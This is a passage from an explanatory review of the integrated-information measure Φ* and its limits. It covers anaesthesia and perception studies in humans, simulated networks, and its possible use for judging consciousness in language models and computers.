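Φ* may differ between waking and anaesthesia, but so do many other quantities, including muscle tone. To measure consciousness, Φ* would have to change with it across different ways of losing and regaining consciousness, even when the other things that usually change with consciousness stay the same.

*Estimating the Integrated Information Measure Phi from High-Density Electroencephalography* (Kim, Hudetz and colleagues, 2018) came closest to testing this. The researchers analysed scalp recordings (EEG) from 19 volunteers. Ten received ketamine, first at a sedative dose and then enough to make them unresponsive. The other nine received propofol followed by isoflurane. Searching for the weakest link among all 96 usable channels was infeasible, so the researchers drew 600 random sets of eight channels, found the weakest link in each, and averaged the results.

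When people lost consciousness, the study's main measure, a version of Φ_H, fell in the alpha band (8 to 13 cycles per second) under both regimens, but rose in the delta, theta and gamma bands. In the alpha band, it stayed below its starting level after people had begun responding again. Under deep isoflurane anaesthesia, five people showed burst suppression, in which the EEG alternates between strong bursts and near silence. The measure was close to zero in the silent periods, but as high as in waking or higher during the bursts.

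Φ* appeared only as a supplementary check. Its pattern across states was broadly similar, except that it remained well above zero during the silent periods, the state in which IIT most clearly predicts a low value. Rescaling a channel leaves Φ* unchanged, so a faint signal does not by itself produce a low score, and any structure left in the signal, including structure from the equipment, can contribute to the score. Kim and colleagues also caution that Φ* requires a Gaussian assumption that EEG under anaesthesia may not satisfy. The result is therefore weak evidence against IIT but a serious problem for using Φ* to gauge consciousness from scalp recordings.

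A simulation by Munn, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Neuronal connected burst cascades bridge macroscale adaptive signatures across arousal states*, suggests that Φ* is greatest when neurons mix single spikes with rapid bursts and nearby neurons receive similar input. They modelled a sheet of large cortical neurons that can fire in either way, and grouped them into 100 clusters to imitate coarse recordings. They used a lag of 15 milliseconds, close to the peak in the monkey, because it gave the highest Φ*. Bursting beyond the best mix kept increasing the firing rate but reduced Φ*.

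Munn and colleagues then matched the model to recordings from macaques moving between sleep and waking, and to human EEG from waking, dreaming and anaesthesia. They used Φ*, signal complexity and a measure of network integration together, so the match helps to explain arousal but does not show that Φ* tracks consciousness better than the other two.

### What people see

IIT also holds that the content of a person's experience has the same structure as the way the system's parts integrate information. Researchers can study this claim in people who stay awake throughout.

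For *Stimulus Set Meaningfulness and Neurophysiological Differentiation*, an early study of this kind, Boly, Sasai and colleagues (2015) scanned six people with functional MRI. Each person watched a four-minute clip of Charlie Chaplin's *City Lights*, the same clip shuffled in four-second pieces, and "TV noise" made by scrambling its pixels, 30 times each. The main measure was how hard the pattern of brain responses was to compress. Relative to each person's maximum, it averaged 0.995 for the film, 0.819 for the shuffled film and 0.593 for the noise. The researchers also report more integration among cortical regions for more meaningful material, and Amari and colleagues cite the study as an application of mismatched decoding. But the film and the noise differ in structure as well as meaning, and the visual system responds to both.

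In *Conscious Perception as Integrated Information Patterns in Human Electrocorticography* (2017), Haun, Oizumi and colleagues avoided that problem by keeping the picture the same while the experience changed. They studied six patients with electrodes on the surface of the brain to locate the source of their epilepsy. In the main task, one eye saw a face while the other saw flashing coloured patterns, which often kept the face out of awareness. Patients rated how visible the face was. A second task used faces hidden by an image shown after them, and a third showed faces plainly.

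For each set of four neighbouring channels, the researchers computed Φ* for all 11 combinations of two or more channels and treated the 11 values as a pattern, rather than looking for a single high or low value. Each calculation used 200 milliseconds of data and lags of 1.5 to 12 milliseconds. They then tested whether trials with the same experience had similar patterns, and repeated the analysis with patterns of entropy and of mutual information.

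Φ* patterns sorted the experiences better than either alternative (p < 0.001 for both). In the three patients with enough trials with a physically identical picture, Φ* also best separated seen from unseen faces. In one patient, a group of channels over the right fusiform gyrus, an area involved in recognising faces, produced similar patterns whenever the patient saw a face, regardless of the task.

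The researchers had chosen the channels for their large rise in Φ* after a picture appeared, which could have favoured Φ*. When they chose channels by entropy or mutual information instead, Φ* still outperformed the other measures, though with lower accuracy. At most locations, no measure performed better than chance. The statistical test treated 22 combinations of patient, task and electrode array as independent, although they came from six people, so the p-values probably make the evidence look stronger than it is. The researchers also used Balduzzi and Tononi's size correction to find the weakest link, but this correction is unreliable for continuous voltages.

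The conclusion is also limited because the study compared Φ* with entropy and mutual information, but not with Φ_G or causal density. Entropy and mutual information include everything a channel does by itself, while Φ* leaves out most of that and keeps what depends on interactions. Haun and colleagues suggest that removing this "noise" may explain Φ*'s advantage, but Φ_G or causal density would remove much of it too. The study supports the idea that interactions between nearby populations of neurons reflect what a person sees, but not the idea that Φ* is the right way to measure them. The researchers say that the study is not a direct test of IIT, because each electrode sums the activity of tens of thousands of neurons and four channels are a tiny part of the system the theory describes.

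## What Φ* can show about artificial systems

Researchers can check Φ* against the Φ of IIT in small simulated networks, but not in a brain, because calculating Φ for anything that size would take far too much computation. Nilsen, Juel and Marshall (2019), in *Evaluating Approximations and Heuristic Measures of Integrated Information*, generated about 2,000 random networks of three to six on-off units, calculated the Φ of IIT 3.0 for each, and compared it with Φ* and several other measures.

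In IIT 3.0, each state of a system has its own Φ, which is calculated from effects as well as causes, and from the contribution of each subset of units as well as that of the whole system. Φ* has only one value per network, so Nilsen and his co-authors compared it with peak Φ, the highest Φ the network reaches in any state.

### Networks with a known answer

Each unit in these networks switched on when its inputs, weighted +1 or −1, added up to at least 1. The networks had no noise. Left alone, each would soon stop changing or repeat a short cycle, so the researchers restarted it from every possible state and joined the runs into one long recording.

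Φ* and peak Φ ranked the networks similarly, with a Spearman correlation of 0.816, compared with 0.537 for Φ_H and peak Φ. But the number of states a network can reach correlated slightly more strongly with peak Φ, at 0.827. In a network without noise, that number limits how much information the present can carry about the past, which in turn limits Φ*. Part of the agreement between Φ* and peak Φ may therefore reflect the total amount of information rather than its integration.

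Many of the networks were also easy cases. A peak Φ of zero means the network can be split into parts without loss, as it can when its connections never loop back. A peak Φ of exactly 1 usually means the network is a simple one-way loop. When the researchers removed both groups, the correlation fell to 0.698 for Φ* and to 0.703 for the count of reachable states.

A low Φ* was a fairly good sign of a low peak Φ, but one cluster of networks had a high Φ* and a low peak Φ. Nilsen and colleagues suggested that this was partly because Φ* cuts the links between parts in both directions at once, while IIT 3.0 cuts them in one direction at a time. Φ* would then be too high for one-way chains and rings. They concluded that Φ* could be useful for comparing groups of networks but was unreliable for any single network.

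Rings do even worse in the current version of the theory, presented in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues, 2023). (The paper's symbol φ* stands for the largest φ among overlapping sets of units and is unrelated to Φ*.) Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues calculated a Φ of 7.65 for a one-way ring of six units and 11,452 for a six-unit network with many cross-connections. Their Φ is the sum of contributions from every subset of units that has its own irreducible cause and effect, and from the overlaps between these subsets. In the ring, only single units contribute. Φ* does not count such subsets, and the one-way ring had the highest Φ* of the six eight-unit networks that Mediano and his co-authors compared.

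### Why the restarts matter

The pair of units that copy each other's last state shows what a recording without restarts can miss. If both units are off, or both are on, nothing ever changes. If only one is on, the pair alternates between 01 and 10 forever. The value of Φ* depends on which of these behaviours the recording contains:

| Recording | I (bits) | I* (bits) | Φ* (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
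| All four states equally often | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Equally long runs from 00 and from 01 | 1.50 | 0.23 | 1.27 |
| Only the alternation between 01 and 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Only 00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The mechanism is the same in all four rows. When the pair rests at 00, nothing varies, so there is no information to lose. During the alternation, each unit flips at every step, so the split model predicts its present perfectly from its own past, even though neither unit has a connection to itself. In the second row, a unit that is off sometimes stays off and sometimes switches on, so its own past doesn't fully predict its present.

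An engineer can put a simulated network into any state, which is rarely possible with a brain. If every state is equally common in the resulting data, Φ* equals the Φ of IIT 2.0. Restarting the network in different states is not enough to guarantee this. Nilsen and his co-authors let each run continue well beyond its restart, so the data from a network that settled quickly consisted mostly of settled states. Most modern neural networks have continuous variables, so the engineer would also have to decide which values to impose.

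### Choices in a language model

A large language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. To produce each token, it passes a long list of numbers through a stack of layers. Attention heads in each layer collect information from earlier tokens, and the layer adds its results to the numbers in the list. One could compute Φ* from the numbers in the list, from the outputs of the heads, or from one summary value per head. These choices define different systems with different parts, so Φ* need not be the same for each.

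"Past" and "present" are also ambiguous. If time runs through the layers, the rule that turns past into present changes at every step, because each layer has its own weights. A researcher would need to calculate a separate Φ* for each pair of neighbouring layers. Each calculation would need many texts, because a single text fixes the activity of every layer, so all the variation comes from the choice of texts.

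If each time step is one token, the weights stay the same from step to step, but the model uses stored results from all earlier tokens. A lag of one step captures only part of this dependence. All the heads also respond to the same text. This shared input acts like the correlated noise in the earlier simulations, so it can change Φ* even when the connections stay the same.

The statistics of the activity should also stay constant during the recording, which is doubtful when a text moves from a question to a calculation to an answer. The practical formula for Φ* requires roughly Gaussian signals, but an attention head's output is commonly summarized by the length of its output vector, which cannot be negative and so cannot be exactly Gaussian.

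Sample size is probably the tightest constraint. A layer with 4,096 variables has about 25 million distinct variances and covariances, and the Gaussian formula breaks down with fewer than 8,193 pairs of past and present states. A 100-token answer has 99 such pairs, enough for at most 49 variables. Even ten variables would be too many for a reliable estimate, because ten streams of pure noise would, by calculation, appear to carry more than half a nat of information from one step to the next, and nearly all of it would count as Φ*. Pooling many answers helps, but it mixes texts with different statistics. A sensible control is to pair past and present states at random, recompute Φ*, and see how much remains.

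### What researchers have measured in language models

Four studies from 2025 and 2026 calculated integrated information or a related quantity for language models. None of them used Φ*.

In *Can "Consciousness" Be Observed from Large Language Model (LLM) Internal States?*, Li (2025) applied the measures of IIT 3.0 and 4.0 to four open models, including Llama 3.1 and Mistral. Li gave the models questions from tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe or intend, along with people's written answers, and treated the order of the tokens as time. To make Φ computable, Li compressed each token's list of numbers to four values and made each value on or off, leaving 16 possible states. If Φ reflected something like the thinking behind the answers, better answers should have a higher Φ. Li found no statistically significant indicators of consciousness.

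The null result is weak evidence about the models themselves. Li built each series by averaging the model's representations of the question, weighted by their similarity to each token of the answer, so the four units are not components that act on one another inside the model. Li also stresses that even a positive result would not have shown that the representations were conscious.

In *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026) recorded the length of each attention head's output vector across 100 generated tokens, using prompts that ranged from grammar correction to creative writing. They then applied integrated information decomposition (ΦID) to pairs of heads. ΦID extends partial information decomposition by tracking how each kind of information carries over from the past into the present. They compared the information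 that stays synergistic from one token to the next with the information that stays redundant.

Synergy was relatively high in the middle layers, and redundancy in the early and late ones. The pattern held across the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, and in a DeepSeek model where the units were "experts", subnetworks that the model switches between. In Pythia-1B, a model with public training snapshots, the pattern was absent at the start of training and emerged gradually.

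The researchers also tested whether the synergistic heads mattered. Switching them off changed the model's predictions more than switching off heads in random order, and adding noise to the most synergistic quarter reduced accuracy on mathematics problems the most. In a small Qwen model, reinforcement learning worked better when it updated only the more synergistic half of the heads than when it updated the redundant half or a random half. Supervised training showed no such difference. The experiments show that these heads are important, but not that synergy is the reason. The comparison heads came from across the model, so the synergistic heads' position in the middle layers could explain some of the effect.

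In *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) applied the same method to Qwen3-8B while it solved school mathematics problems and found a similar peak in the middle layers. In a Gemma model, accuracy fell most when they removed the synergistic heads and least when they removed the redundant ones. They also tested whether the middle layers represent abstract rules, such as the pattern ABBA shared by "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil". A classifier trained on one set of words best recognised the patterns in the other set when it used the middle layers' output.

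This supports the idea that the middle layers combine information, but it is not a fully independent check on the synergy measure. Both groups reduced each head to the length of its output, which leaves out the output's direction and so most of what the head contributes. The result also depends on which components are measured. When Zhang and colleagues measured only the feed-forward part of each layer, which works on each token separately, the sharp peak became a gradual rise towards the later middle layers.

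*Toward IIT-Inspired Consciousness in LLMs* (2026) describes a training method that rewards a model for "intrinsic information", calculated for each token it produces. This quantity represents a system's power to constrain its own causes and effects. The researchers chose it because Φ required too much computation, but it does not measure integration because it omits the requirement that the system be irreducible to its parts. They state that having such features does not make a model conscious.

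### The program and the machine

According to IIT, no measurement of observed activity, including Φ*, could settle whether an AI system is conscious. The theory concerns what the machine's physical units can do to one another. To find that out, one must set the units to each possible state and record what follows, giving every state equal weight. Albantakis and her co-authors argue that even a system that never changes state could have an experience, provided its units would still respond if something disturbed them. Φ* would be zero for such a system, as it is for the copying pair at rest.

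*Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory* (Marshall, Findlay and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a model computer of 117 units that simulates a network of four. The four-unit network forms a single whole with a high Φ for its size. The computer reproduces the network's sequence of states, taking eight of its own updates for each step, but as a whole it has no integrated information. It breaks up into 24 small systems, each with a Φ of 6 or less. Programming the computer to simulate a different network hardly changes this, because its parts are still connected in the same way.

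Φ* could not distinguish the computer from the original network it simulates. Four of the computer's registers hold the simulated state. Recording these registers once every eight updates would produce the same data as recording the original network, and therefore the same Φ*. The same problem arises with a language model, because its activations are values that a program stores and updates, and the same program can run on very different chips.

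Recording the chip's activity instead would not make Φ* a substitute for Φ. Marshall and colleagues write that measures such as Φ* can provide practical approximations but "cannot be reliably used to test the theory itself". Their result applies to conventional computers, which funnel activity through narrow bottlenecks. They do not rule out conscious machines, and they propose studying neuromorphic chips, whose layout is closer to a brain's.

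Computational functionalists reject the premise because they think consciousness depends on performing the right computation, whatever the hardware. In their view, if the four-unit network were conscious, a computer that carried out the same computation would be conscious too. Marshall and his co-authors call this an assumption, and their model shows that it conflicts with IIT. But the model cannot show which view is correct, because it assumes IIT's postulates. The researchers accept that confidence in IIT's conclusions about machines depends on how well the theory holds up in tests on humans.

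Functionalism does not make Φ* a test for consciousness either, because Φ* depends on how a system encodes its states. Take two on-off units that count to four and start again. In ordinary binary, they go through 00, 01, 10 and 11. The second unit flips at every step, so its own past accounts for 1 of the 2 bits of information that the system's past carries about its present, and Φ* is 1 bit. In Gray code, the order is 00, 01, 11, 10. Neither unit's past predicts its own present, so Φ* is 2 bits. Both systems do the same counting, so a functionalist who cares only about that function has no reason to think the second is more conscious. A functionalist who thinks the internal organisation matters would still need an argument that Φ* measures the relevant part of it.

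### Φ* as a measure of dynamics

One can also use Φ* to describe a network's activity without taking a position on consciousness. In *Integrated Information as a Measure of Cognitive Processes in Coupled Genetic Repressilators*, Abrego and Zaikin (2019) simulated cells containing three genes that suppress one another in a cycle, which makes the protein levels rise and fall. The cells exchange signalling molecules, and denser populations synchronise. Φ*, Φ_I and Φ_H all detected the transition from disordered to synchronised activity. The study concerned the cells' collective behaviour, so it did not matter whether any of the three measures matched Φ.

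Researchers could use Φ* to check whether the middle-layer peak found with ΦID in language models depends on the chosen definition of redundancy, since Φ* does not need one. If Φ* also peaked in the middle layers, the pattern would be less likely to come from that definition. The recordings already used for ΦID would be enough, because a pair of attention heads has only one possible partition and seven distinct variances and covariances to estimate.
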